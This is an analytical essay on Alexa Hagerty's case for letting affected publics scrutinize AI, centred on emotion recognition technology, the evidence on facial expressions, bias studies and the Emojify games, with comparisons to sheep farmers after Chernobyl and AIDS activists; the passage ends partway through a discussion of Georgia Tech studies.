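# Alexa Hagerty's case for public participation in scrutinizing AI harms

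## Alexa Hagerty, Dovetail Labs and emotion recognition

Alexa Hagerty is an anthropologist who studies technology and human rights. She argues that people affected by an AI system should examine it themselves and help decide whether anyone should use it, work that engineers, auditors and regulators mostly do. "We can no longer say that AI ethics is only the domain of specialists," she said in an interview for Nesta's report *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* (2021). Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had funded some of her research.

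That research concerned emotion recognition technology, software that infers what a person feels, usually from an image of the face. The technology is a good test of her argument because psychologists disagree about whether this inference is possible, and because most people know something about faces and feelings without training.

### Hagerty's career

Hagerty earned her doctorate at Stanford University. Her fieldwork has included exhuming the mass graves of people their own governments had "disappeared", and in 2023 she published a book on forensic exhumation, *Still Life with Bones*. The description of her TEDx talk *Dangerous Data* connects this work to AI through the archive, because a state that keeps records on its citizens can turn those records against them.

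In 2021, when her emotion recognition project came out, Hagerty was a research associate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Tech Monitor reported. She is now an affiliate of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to its profile of her. Her interests there include biometric and forensic technology, surveillance in public health, and how communities resist or refuse technologies. One of her methods is ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their own setting.

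Headline, one of her publishers, also calls her a scholar of science, technology and society. The field, more often called science and technology studies (STS), examines how society influences science and technology, and how they influence it. To someone with that training, "does this software work?" is an incomplete question unless it specifies who is asking and what they want the software for.

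### Dovetail Labs

Hagerty founded Dovetail Labs with Igor Rubinov, also an anthropologist. According to *Postes actifs de Igor Rubinov*, a page on the French investor-data site Zonebourse, Dovetail Labs is based in San Francisco and brings social science insights to technology development.

Dovetail's work on emotion recognition began with a grant. In September 2019 Nesta and three other funders opened a £500,000 programme for experiments in "collective intelligence", by which they meant combining groups of people, data and technology to work on social problems. They gave 15 projects up to £31,250 each. Dovetail's project had a team of four: Hagerty, Rubinov, Joe McCraw, and Alexandra Albert of University College London, whom Nesta had introduced to the others.

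Albert specialised in citizen science, research in which people who are not professional scientists help to produce the knowledge, such as by counting birds for a national survey. When Nesta announced the grants, it said Dovetail planned to set up "citizen science labs". Taking part was meant to teach people about the biases and risks of emotion recognition, and the team would test whether it did. Participants would also produce measurements and quick ethnographic observations relevant to the scientific dispute over whether emotions are the same everywhere. In the spring of 2021, the team launched Emojify, a website of short games.

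### How software assigns a feeling to a face

The software first finds a face in the image, then aligns it, and then classifies it, as Eva Ferron explains in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Gender and the Machine*, her account of a November 2025 event.

Lining up means rotating and scaling the image so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions; otherwise a tilted head might be mistaken for an expression. Older programs then measure features that an engineer chose, such as how far the corners of the mouth have risen. Programs that use deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, instead learn from examples which visual patterns best separate one label from another. Finally, the software uses these measurements to score each label on a short list, commonly happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger, and outputs the label with the highest score.

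Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes a conference in Liverpool in February 2020 where 24 cameras followed visitors around the exhibition floor and captured their facial movements at five to ten frames a second. Software from Zenus, a Texas company, converted the images into estimates of "happiness" and "engagement".

Most problems arise earlier, in training. Engineers collect many pictures of faces, pay people to label them "happy" or "angry", and adjust the network until its output matches the labels. But a person labelling a stranger's photograph can't check what the stranger felt, the way anyone can check whether a picture shows an apple. The network therefore learns to reproduce guesses, and a high score on a test set labelled the same way shows only that it reproduces them well. Some companies go further. Zenus told Scientific American that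 its checks included live tests in which people reported how they felt when the camera took their picture.

### Basic emotions theory and the 2019 review

A short list of emotion labels makes sense only if there are only a few emotions, each with its own facial expression. Basic emotions theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed in the 1960s, holds that a few emotions are biologically fixed and that people everywhere show them with the same expressions.

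The best-known evidence for the theory comes from the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen worked with the Fore, an Indigenous group. They showed volunteers sets of photographs of people making the six expressions while a translator gave a brief cue. For disgust, the translator said the person was looking at something that smelled bad. The Fore matched faces to cues almost exactly as people in Japan, Brazil and the United States did. Ekman and Friesen later compiled an atlas of facial movements, the Facial Action Coding System, and engineers built on both the atlas and the theory. Kate Crawford, who studies the social consequences of AI, told Scientific American that the theory appealed to engineers because its limited set of expressions and emotions suits what the tools can do. Emine Akar wrote in the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines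 misread our feelings* (2025) that most commercial systems still rely on the theory.

The Fore experiment is good evidence that people can match a posed face to a story. It leaves open whether people make that face when they have the corresponding feeling, and whether someone who makes the face has the feeling. A recruiter or border guard with a camera needs to know the latter.

In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and several colleagues published a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression for the Association for Psychological Science. In the newspaper article *Feeling uneasy*, Hagerty and Albert (2021) report the review's conclusion that science does not support the common assumption that an observer can readily infer a person's emotional state from facial movements. Barrett told Scientific American that a smile may cover pain or convey sympathy.

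An invented example shows why this is so damaging. Suppose 1,000 people sit for job interviews and 100 of them are angry. Sixty of the angry people scowl, and so do 90 of the other 900, because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. Software that detects scowls perfectly will flag 150 people as angry, 90 of whom are not. A better camera or a larger training set of scowls would not fix this, because the error lies in inferring anger from a scowl.

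The review's findings are compatible with faces carrying some information about emotion. In the same example, scowlers are angry four times as often as candidates in general. Barrett accepts that this kind of software becomes more accurate when it averages over a crowd, as Zenus's does, and is dangerous to rely on when it judges one person. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, uses a modified version of Microsoft's software in robots that teach social behaviour to autistic children, and defends it on the ground that it is right more often than chance. Nesta's report describes the theory as "increasingly challenged (if not outright debunked)". Scientific American's "hotly debated" is safer, though the case against reading an individual's feelings from their face is much stronger than that phrase suggests.

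Ekman, who worked on early versions of the technology, now wants governments to regulate it heavily because he considers it a serious threat to privacy. His complaint differs from Barrett's. People are misjudged and insulted when the technology gets their feelings wrong, but it intrudes on their inner lives only to the extent that it works.

### Racial and gender bias

Lauren Rhue, an information systems scientist at the University of Maryland, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, one from Microsoft and one from the Chinese company Face++. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ labelled Black players angry twice as often, and Microsoft's service labelled them contemptuous three times as often when the expression was ambiguous. Rhue thinks the most likely cause is bias in the labelled training images,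 in which case the software would have learned the labellers' prejudices.

Hagerty relies on this result, though she and Albert concede that there is little research on racial bias in emotion recognition. The result comes from tests of two products before 2021 on one set of photographs, so it cannot give the error rate of anything on sale today. It fits with other findings. In 2020 Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues put pictures of members of the US Congress through similar services. The researchers counted 86 percent of the men and 91 percent of the women as smiling. Detecting a smile requires recognizing a visible movement of the mouth, not a theory of emotion, but Google's service attached the label "smile" to more than 90 percent of the women and fewer than 25 percent of the men.

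Better training data might fix this sort of fault. Hagerty and Albert also ask whether people would want such intimate surveillance even if the software read everyone's emotions correctly, which can't be determined by testing its accuracy.

### Where organisations use it

In July 2025, Akar listed facial analysis in classrooms, mood detection from the voice in call centres, the tracking of employees' engagement, and the study of shoppers' reactions to products and adverts. Ferron gave more specific examples later that year. Realeyes, a London firm, sells brands a webcam tool that classifies how viewers respond to online content. Video-interview platforms have offered to score job candidates for enthusiasm and confidence. Network Rail and British train operators tested Amazon's image-analysis software in several major stations to estimate passengers' age, gender and emotions. Campaigners documented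 the trial from papers they had obtained.

These are examples, and nobody seems to have a count. In *We Cannot Begin to Talk About Benefits*, a 2021 interview with the Goethe-Institut, Hagerty said that organisations largely use the technology without public knowledge or consent, often as part of a facial recognition system. Ferron explains that the two technologies use the same cameras and the same first steps, so an operator who already runs facial recognition can add emotion labels by switching on one more classifier. This secrecy makes public debate difficult, because people cannot object to a use they don't know about.

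Hagerty already had a firm view of emotion recognition when she invited the public to deliberate on it, which matters when judging what her project found. In the same interview, she called for scientific review, human rights assessments and regulation, and said that governments should ban some uses of the technology and possibly all of them. The European Union has since prohibited certain uses in workplaces and education.

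### The affected public and the experts

The "affected public" of an AI system is the people it is used on or whose lives it changes, whether or not they chose it. In hiring, that means the candidate in front of the webcam. "Expert-led governance" is oversight in which specialists such as evaluators, auditors and regulators find and judge the risks of AI. A person can belong to both groups, since an auditor may also apply for jobs, but expert-led governance relies on the judgment of specialists rather than that of the affected public.

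People affected by a technology seldom all agree about it. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan told the Edinburgh audience that respondents in her studies disliked emotion recognition overall. Yet in her 2025 survey with Alexis Shore Ingber, people of colour viewed it more favourably than white participants did, which is surprising given Rhue's results. Disabled, trans and non-binary respondents were less comfortable than others with its use at work. Any proposal to let affected people decide needs a way to handle such disagreements.

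Hagerty's most developed recent statement on participation concerns a different technology, AI that translates into or generates British Sign Language (BSL). British public services have begun to buy these systems. *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) describes technical faults that a fluent signer is well placed to notice. Many developers train their systems on video of interpreters, who tend to sign more deliberately than Deaf people do in everyday conversation. Many also tag signs with simple English words, which loses the grammar that BSL expresses through space. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell want Deaf people to be involved from the first discussion of a purchase, paid at professional rates, and explicitly entitled to recommend that the public body buy no AI at all.

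On Bluesky, Hagerty wrote that the message "applies everywhere: communities affected by AI should lead its procurement". In 2021 she had spoken of bringing communities into the discussion "so they can have a say". Leading is more than having a say, though it is unclear how much more. Hickman and colleagues call for "genuine authority to halt or redirect procurement". But they also ask public bodies to record where final authority lies and to give reasons when they reject a recommendation, and a community has no veto if officials can reject its advice.

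### Timeline

- **2019:** Hagerty and Rubinov publish a global review of research on the social effects of AI, arguing that these effects vary from one society to another. Barrett and colleagues publish their review of facial expressions in the same year.
- **2021:** The Dovetail team launches Emojify in the spring, and Nesta reports on the project in October.
- **2022 and 2023:** Hagerty and co-authors publish articles on software in Argentina for predicting teenage pregnancy.
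- **2025:** Hickman, Hagerty and Powell publish their report on sign-language AI.

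## Why Hagerty says the public must examine AI

Hagerty's case for public scrutiny is scattered over a literature review, a newspaper article and several interviews. Put together, it has four premises.

1. AI is a "technosocial system", technology inseparable from the society that builds and uses it, so its harms depend on where people use it, as Hagerty and Rubinov argue in *Global AI Ethics* (2019).
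2. A system can hurt people even when it works, so whether to have it is not just a technical question. Hagerty and Albert argued this in their 2021 article.
3. Developers frame the debate about their own technology, Hagerty told Nesta.
4. If the public does not deliberate about a technology, its beneficial uses become an excuse for wider ones, she told Tech Monitor.

Hagerty concludes that AI ethics "must involve everyone", but she tends not to distinguish between debating AI, investigating it and making decisions about it. She and Albert wrote that emotion recognition raises questions needing "everyone's deliberation, input and action". A reader could accept one of these roles for the public and reject another. In a trial, for example, witnesses supply evidence, and jurors decide the case without investigating it themselves.

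### Harm depends on the place

Work on the 2019 review began in December 2018 and took nine weeks. Sixteen researchers, reading in more than a dozen languages, went through over 800 journal articles and monographs on Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Southern and Eastern Europe. They focused on fourteen countries and wrote reports of 30 to 60 pages, which a core team then combined. Microsoft paid for the research.

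Hagerty and Rubinov found little systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere, so they drew on studies of technologies they considered similar, such as social media, mobile phones and CCTV. They concluded that AI would probably affect different societies in very different ways. They also concluded that AI's tendency to deepen inequality, which researchers had documented in the United States, extends to other countries, and that poorer countries may suffer more of the harm and get less of the benefit.

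One of their examples shows how a harm can depend on place. In Brazilian Portuguese, Facebook's "like" button is labeled *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". An Indigenous group in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, trying to recover its land from agribusinesses, posted videos of attacks by private militias and photographs of funerals. Many users thought the posts important but did not want to "enjoy" them. Facebook's ranking software treated the lack of clicks as a lack of interest and showed the posts to fewer people, a problem that an engineer testing the software in California would have missed.

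The review's claims about AI are therefore largely extrapolated from phones, cameras and social networks. The extrapolation is reasonable, and Hagerty and Rubinov mostly hedge it, but it is weaker evidence than "over 800 works" might suggest.

Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023) later presented a direct case in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*. In April 2018, the governor of the northern Argentine province of Salta said on television that technology could identify, by name and address, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers. Officials had collected data on girls and young women aged 10 to 19 but had not sought any from boys or men. Five days after the broadcast, feminist activists published an open letter calling the system dangerously inadequate for addressing the social and economic causes of teenage pregnancy. In July, machine-learning specialists at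 the University of Buenos Aires reported that the developers had evaluated the model on data they had also used to train it, and that the data could not have answered the question of which girls would become pregnant anyway.

The specialists left social context out of their report, and experience of life in Salta would not have exposed the reused test data. The activists were not all laypeople, as one of the letter's nine signatories, Ana Pérez Declercq, seems to be the anthropologist whose research on contraceptive care in the province Hagerty and colleagues cite. None of this scrutiny gave anyone control over the system. The World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit, urged the ministry responsible to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model was supposed to relate to teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of these things.

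If AI's harms vary from place to place, someone has to investigate them locally, and residents are obvious candidates. This is a good reason to involve the affected public in investigating AI, but a much weaker reason to give them the final decision, because people can know a great deal about a harm without being the right ones to weigh it against everything else.

### Harm from systems that work

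Hagerty and Albert borrow a distinction from the AI researcher Deborah Raji between the harm facial recognition does when it fails and the harm it does when it works. It can make more errors on people of colour, and someone can use even a perfect system to harass a community.

The 2019 review gives an example that does not involve AI. Saudi women at the time needed a male guardian's signed consent to travel abroad, and a government service accurately notified the guardian by text message when a woman left the country. The activist Manal al-Sharif objected by telling her Twitter followers whenever her husband received a message.

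Accuracy still matters, but an engineer who can measure how reliably the messages arrive has no special authority to decide whether a husband should get them. This is Hagerty's strongest support for public debate. It removes one argument for leaving the decision to technical specialists, but it does not show that the public should decide directly, since an elected parliament or a court applying human rights law could decide instead.

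Other advocates of participation are more explicit about power. The legal scholar Michele Gilman's definition, which introduces Data & Society's *Databite No. 155*, includes "decision-making power" for the people a system is most likely to affect. Albert, discussing emotion recognition in LBC's *Scientists create online game to show risks of AI emotion recognition*, complained that "it is tech companies who make the decisions". She said "real public input or deliberation" was missing, but companies could listen to a great deal of input and still make every decision.

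### Framing and the spread of beneficial uses

Hagerty told Nesta that conversations about emotion recognition were "almost entirely framed by the people who develop this technology". For example, Shazeda Ahmed, one of the researchers on the 2019 review, told Tech Monitor that private companies in China treat any problem with emotion recognition as a problem of accuracy and do not ask whether its basic assumptions are wrong.

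"Almost entirely" was too strong for facial recognition even in 2021. Hagerty and Albert themselves report that more than 40 civil society organisations had called for a ban in the European Union, that police use of it faced legal challenges in Britain, and that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had halted sales. The phrase was more accurate for emotion recognition, which had attracted far less attention. Even there, the premise only shows that someone other than the developers should help to frame the debate. Independent psychologists, such as those who reviewed the evidence on facial expressions in 2019, could do that without public participation.

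Some developers propose emotion recognition as an aid for autistic people in social situations. Hagerty fears that such beneficial uses could make the technology seem legitimate before the public has considered it, and then "get used as an excuse for wider implementation". Her prediction is plausible, since an operator who already has the cameras can add emotion labels cheaply, but she gives no case in which it came true. Ahmed found Chinese systems used to monitor drivers for distress and others used to look for lies during police interrogations. This shows that benign and coercive uses coexist, but not that one led to the other.

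If Hagerty is right about this, the public needs more than a debate. A company can attend a discussion of an autism aid and then sell the same software to the police. To prevent that, someone must have the power to refuse the wider use before the system is in place.

### Two tensions

In their 2019 review, Hagerty and Rubinov called for "rigorous, independent ethnographic research", not public inquiry. The review could be read, uncharitably, as an argument for hiring more anthropologists.

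Hagerty and Rubinov retell a story from the medical literature about a doctor in California who was treating a Mexican immigrant with HIV and his four-year-old son, who was also HIV positive. The man kept missing the boy's appointments, and the doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs were getting in the way. The anthropologist learned what the man had known all along, that he drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work. On this view, ethnography supports participation by conveying what affected people know to those who need to hear it. Dovetail originally planned to go further and have participants in its citizen science labs make ethnographic observations themselves.

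The reply is sound but limited. On this account, the bus driver's knowledge was indispensable, but the anthropologist still asked the questions and the doctor still ran the clinic. The review supports an investigation that depends on the affected public, but it doesn't settle whether they should lead it.

Hagerty's case for public participation is also in tension with the reviews, regulation and bans she called for in her Goethe-Institut interview, because scientists, lawyers and officials would do most of that work. She called the uses she wanted to ban "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". If that is true, the public would be wrong to vote for them, even after careful deliberation.

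Hagerty could reply that rights limit what any majority may do, and that the public can deliberate within those limits, as it already does in democracies. People with firm opinions can still call for a debate, as referendum campaigners do. Rubinov suggested that the technology be managed with great care, "if not paused indefinitely, while we have a conversation about this". A pause fits better with public deliberation than a ban does, because the public can still decide either way.

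This works for a ban on some uses. If rights rule out every use, though, the public has nothing to decide, and deliberation becomes a way to persuade people. Hagerty's talk page, TEDxJacksonville's *Alexa Hagerty, PhD*, is somewhat like this. It invites readers to play the Emojify games and, a few lines later, to sign an Amnesty International petition against facial recognition for mass surveillance.

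Hagerty's case is harder to make where the public approves of a system, as her own review with Rubinov shows. It reports that state surveillance seemed to cause little controversy in Singapore, and that the Chinese public generally saw the country's social credit system, a set of schemes for enforcing laws and punishing "dishonest" behaviour, as beneficial. Hagerty and Rubinov point out that young, educated city-dwellers were the keenest on social credit, perhaps because they gained most from it, and that few accounts existed from anyone on a blacklist. Hagerty can therefore fairly answer that the surveys mostly reached people the system treats well. But that answer commits her to giving the people a system harms more weight than the general public, and the word "everyone" does not convey that.

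### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Scholars in science and technology studies had been arguing about lay people and experts for decades before Hagerty wrote about AI. Many of them start from the sociologist Brian Wynne's 1992 study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

The Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986, and rain brought radioactive caesium down on the British hills. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. The restrictions, which soon extended to Scotland, affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the British flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

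The ministry chose a three-week ban because its scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, leaving the grass clean. Caesium binds to lowland clay, but the Cumbrian fells are largely acid peat, where plants can still absorb it, so the sheep went on eating it. The ministry extended the ban indefinitely, and the last farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The Times Higher Education reviewer, in *Woolly thinking in the field*, had little patience with this style of research but accepted that the official advice was based on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils.

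The farmers had not known how caesium behaves in peat either, but they knew about sheep. When officials advised them to keep their flocks on the less contaminated valley grass, the farmers knew it would run out and that they needed it for later in the year. Scientists also spread different doses of bentonite, a clay that absorbs caesium, on plots of land and fenced sheep in to compare the effects. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition in an enclosure and spoil the comparison. The scientists went ahead, then abandoned the trial for much the reason the farmers had given.

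Many farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, but they had no instruments to check. Officials insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Later measurements showed that the farmers were partly right. Only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne argued in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that whether people believe scientists depends on how much they trust them, and that this trust depends on people's social relationships and identities. Officials tended to blame public distrust on ignorance of science, but the farmers had good reason to distrust advisers who ignored how a hill farm works.

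### AIDS activists and drug trials

The sociologist Steven Epstein described a different group of outsiders in *Impure Science* (1996). In the 1980s, American researchers tested AIDS drugs by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo. Many trials excluded people who were taking other medicines. In theory, this design meant that any difference between the groups would be due to the drug.

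The patients had a fatal disease and no other treatment. Some paid chemists to analyse their capsules and dropped out if they had the placebo. Others shared pills so that everyone would get some of the drug, or lied about their other medicines to get into the trial. Activists, many of them in ACT UP, knew this because they and their friends were doing it. They argued that researchers should admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Participants would then have less reason to cheat, and the results would apply to the people doctors would treat.

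The activists taught themselves enough virology and trial design to argue with researchers, and by the early 1990s they had seats on committees of the federal trials programme. In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an inhaled drug against a pneumonia that killed many AIDS patients, based on data from trials run by community groups of doctors and patients. The activists sometimes disagreed about what to ask for. After campaigning for faster approvals, some asked the agency in 1994 not to rush a new drug, saquinavir, because they wanted better evidence first.

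These activists debated the trials in public, found out what was going wrong in them, and won a share in running them. Hagerty doesn't distinguish between these three activities. But the activists did them by becoming nearly experts over years, with their lives at stake.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch retell the farmers' story in *The science of the lambs*, and the next chapter of their book covers the AIDS activists. By 2000 STS had many such cases. Steven Yearley wrote in *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* that local knowledge had "commonly proven more sensitive" to local conditions than expert accounts. He also called these cases "favored sites" for research. Researchers who study lay knowledge look for places where it mattered, so their cases are not evidence of how often lay people are right.

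The farmers and patients had experience-based expertise, which is reliable knowledge that people without formal credentials gain by living or working with something. A job candidate whom software scans once, for twenty minutes, has little experience of the software. She knows better than anyone whether she was nervous or only squinting, which is what the software is supposed to infer. But she cannot learn from her own interview that the software rates Black faces as angrier than white ones. Rhue had to compare many photographs to find that out. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examined Wynne's case to separate expertise from political rights. The candidate's situation shows why someone might want to separate them, since her claim to a say doesn't depend on special knowledge.

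### Irwin, Jasanoff and Hagerty's own references

The sociologist Alan Irwin used the phrase "citizen science" in a 1995 book of that name to mean both science that serves citizens' needs and science that citizens carry out themselves. One of his cases was the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. British government advisers judged it safe if workers used it as directed. The farm workers' union replied that in real fields the protective clothing was often missing, the instructions had been lost and the wind blew. The advisers had assessed the chemical under conditions that many workers never experienced. Similarly, an AI developer can test software on users unlike the people it will affect.

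Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, argued for debate in her 2003 essay "Technologies of Humility". Governments rely on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. She argued that these methods give too much weight to what experts can measure and shut out challenges to how the problem is posed. She proposed that governments also ask how they have framed an issue, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society can learn from what happens, and she wanted citizens to help answer these questions. Hagerty's complaint that developers frame the debate closely resembles Jasanoff's argument.

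Hagerty's references only partly support a link between these four scholars and her work. In the 2019 review, she and Rubinov cite the STS scholar Bruno Latour and a 2017 article by Jasanoff for the point that technologies enter a world that history and politics have already shaped. In the paper on Argentina, Hagerty and colleagues borrow from Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", a society's shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology will help to bring about. Neither paper's notes include Wynne, Epstein, Irwin or "Technologies of Humility". Hagerty's work resembles that of the four scholars, but she does not claim theirs as its source in these two papers. Citizen science probably reached her project through Albert, whose research group was called Extreme Citizen Science.

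Hagerty relies on writers about technology, poverty and race, including Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, for the view that AI harms disadvantaged people most. She and Rubinov quote Eubanks's warning that "systems tested in low rights environments will eventually be used on everyone". If Eubanks is right, welfare claimants and migrants will often encounter a harmful system years before the professionals who might be asked to audit it, so anyone who wants early warning would do well to ask claimants and migrants first.

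## The Emojify project and what came of it

Hagerty wants the public to deliberate about AI, and Emojify was her team's attempt to start that. It began as a rather different project. Nesta had agreed to fund "citizen science labs" that would test whether taking part changed people's minds about emotion recognition.

By the time Nesta published the results in October 2021, the labs had become a website, and the question had changed from whether taking part changes minds to whether games can engage the public in complex debates about the technology. Publishing a game and counting the people who play it is almost enough to answer the new question, but a researcher who wants to learn whether taking part changes minds also has to know what people thought beforehand.

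Nesta gives no reason for the new question. The pandemic is the obvious possibility, since many of Nesta's grantees had to move workshops to Zoom or cancel them, but Nesta does not name Dovetail as one of them. Albert did say that the team worried about burdening people who were already exhausted, and so had to convey a lot of information while keeping it "engaging and fun". Hagerty told Tech Monitor that the team chose games because it wanted "wide reach" and liked the idea of serious games, which are designed to inform or prompt reflection as well as entertain.

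### A visit to the site

The home page showed a hand-drawn smiley and the question "Is emotion recognition technology 'emojifying' you?" Visitors could watch a video about how the software reduces whatever a face is doing to something like an emoji, and then play two games.

In Wink/Blink, players guessed whether each picture showed a wink or a blink. To answer, they needed the paragraph beside it, which described the situation. At the end, they learned that emotion recognition software in everyday use works without such a description.

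Anthropologists will recognise the example from Clifford Geertz, who borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's comparison of a wink and a twitch to explain what ethnographers do. The eyelid moves the same way in both, and only someone who understands the situation can tell that the wink is a signal.

According to Nesta, the game Wink/Blink shows that the software can't tell a wink from a blink because it can't understand context. Tech Monitor makes the safer claim that the software doesn't have the context. A player without the paragraph of context would be guessing too, and a program that could read it might do as well as the player. The game is a good argument against people or machines judging anyone from a picture alone.

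In Fake Smile, players pulled faces at their webcam and tried to make real emotion recognition software register happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger. A player who can trigger all six without feeling any of them has shown that the software responds to facial expressions rather than feelings.

Almost any result of this game would have made the technology look bad. If the software labelled a fake smile "happy", the player had fooled it, and if it labelled the smile "sad", it was inaccurate. TNW's *Can AI read your emotions?* (2021) includes a picture of its writer's smile, which the software labelled "sad", with the comment that it "is not my 'sad' face, no matter what the AI says". Neither result shows how often the software misjudges people who aren't performing for it, because players did not record what they felt.

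Afterwards, visitors could answer optional questions, such as whether they had come across the technology before and whether they found it useful or concerning. The team planned to use the answers in an academic paper on citizen science, LBC reported. Visitors also got a long list of further reading.

The researchers said that the site did not collect or save any images or any data from the emotion software. This was a sensible choice for a project about surveillance, but without a record of faces and labels, the team could not work out whose expressions the software misread. Emojify therefore could not add to the limited evidence on racial bias. Nesta's account of the results mentions neither the measurements nor the ethnographic observations in the original plan.

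### What the numbers show

Emojify received 15,207 unique visits during its four-week test. The total later passed 40,000, after the team promoted the site on social media and journalists covered it in countries including Brazil, Israel, Japan and India. The team had expected far fewer. Nesta's grant was at most £31,250, or less than £1 a visit.

Nesta reported that most of the people who gave feedback "remained sceptical" of emotion recognition "as a result of taking part". These phrases conflict, because people who remained sceptical must have been sceptical before they played. The respondents' main worries were that the technology is inaccurate and oversimplifies human emotions. Albert found "a lot of shock and concern" in the responses, as well as humour.

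Nesta doesn't say how many people answered the questions. The promised academic paper does not seem to have appeared, so the only public record of what visitors thought is a few lines in Nesta's report.

Nesta concluded that a serious game was an effective way to engage the public, and counted the visits as success in raising awareness. The visits show that a small team with a small grant can get tens of thousands of people to look at a subject few had heard of. But they aren't evidence that anyone learned anything or even played, since someone who closed the page after five seconds still counted as a visit. The visitors had also selected themselves, many presumably after reading news stories about the technology's risks. Nesta reports no comparison of their views before and after the games, or with the views of people who hadn't played.

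The team could easily have fixed part of this by asking a random half of the site's visitors the questions before the games and the other half afterwards. Any large difference between the two halves' answers would probably have come from the games, as long as similar numbers in each half stayed to answer. This design is close to the experiment Nesta originally agreed to fund.

Nesta also reports that the visitors' "nuanced personal reflections" confirmed the team's hypothesis that people are hard to reduce to simple data points when they debate the ethics of technology. It is hard to imagine written comments that would have refuted this. The team also held citizen science to a more demanding standard, that it should lead people to think about an issue and then act on it. Nesta describes plenty of thinking by visitors but does not report that any of them acted.

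### What a survey can add

Emojify's answers can't show what the public thinks, in Britain or anywhere else. To study British opinion for *On manipulation by emotional AI*, researchers at four British universities held ten focus groups with 46 people in total, using fictional scenarios to make the technology concrete. They then surveyed 2,068 adults who matched the UK population demographically about ten uses of software that profiles emotions, from text and voice as well as faces. The researchers included both positive and negative statements and tried to avoid "leading and dystopian framings". Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice.

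Percentages from a random sample of that size usually fall within about two points of the true figure for the whole population. Nobody could calculate such a margin for Emojify, even if all 40,000 visitors had answered, because nobody knows how those visitors differ from the people who never came.

Emojify's visitors worried most about accuracy, while the focus groups repeatedly raised manipulation. The most likely explanation is that people worry about what they have just encountered. Emojify's visitors had been watching software make mistakes, and the focus groups had been discussing scenarios about social media and toys. Opinions also depend on how the technology is used. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 3,500 people in which most accepted emotion recognition in advertising but not in hiring.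 Emojify asked whether emotion recognition is useful or concerning in general, which would miss this difference.

Unlike people who have played the games, many survey respondents give an opinion on something they have never tried and first heard of a minute earlier. A researcher could get the benefits of both methods by paying a representative sample to play the games.

### Did players investigate anything?

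Players investigated very little, because they could not choose what to test and the designers had built both games to expose particular flaws. Rubinov told LBC that he wanted people to see what the technology "might get wrong".

The video was blunter than the games. According to TNW, it told visitors that "these systems" read Black men's faces as angrier than white men's, whatever their expression. This sounds like Rhue's result with the basketball players, but the sentence TNW quotes lacks the caution of Hagerty and Albert's newspaper article.

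If a team teaches visitors that a technology is flawed and then asks whether it worries them, the answers partly reflect the teaching. There is nothing wrong with teaching them, especially when the science behind the product is as weak as the 2019 review of facial expressions found. But Hagerty had also told the Goethe-Institut that "we cannot begin to talk about benefits" while the technology was flawed, discriminatory and poorly regulated. Her visitors' scepticism is therefore weak evidence of what people would conclude if they heard both sides.

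Hagerty told Tech Monitor, speaking of the Emojify project, that "what we have done here is open a conversation". On this view, the games give people enough knowledge to join a later debate. In *AI is increasingly being used to identify emotions*, published in The Conversation, she and Albert went further, inviting visitors to contribute ideas that would "generate new knowledge" about the technology's effects.

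Hagerty's reply is partly reasonable, since citizens' juries also begin with a briefing. But their organisers normally call witnesses who disagree, and then the jurors talk to one another. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Emojify's visitors heard opposing views or talked to one another. Nesta reported in 2021 that the team planned to use the answers to design "further (and deeper) deliberative projects", so the team apparently did not regard the website as deliberation in itself. Visitors' ideas can contribute to new knowledge only if someone publishes them.

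### The Georgia Tech studies

Howell and colleagues at Georgia Tech let participants find out more about emotion recognition. They recruited 22 people across the United States to try Morphcast, a commercial emotion recognition product, in their daily lives. For each entry, participants photographed their own face and surroundings and wrote down how they felt before seeing Morphcast's labels, which they rated for accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers asked for about ten entries over a week and then interviewed each person for about an hour.

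This order fixes the main fault in Fake Smile, because participants had already recorded a feeling against which the software's output could be checked. Repetition also helped, because someone who has used the software ten times may see a pattern in its mistakes.

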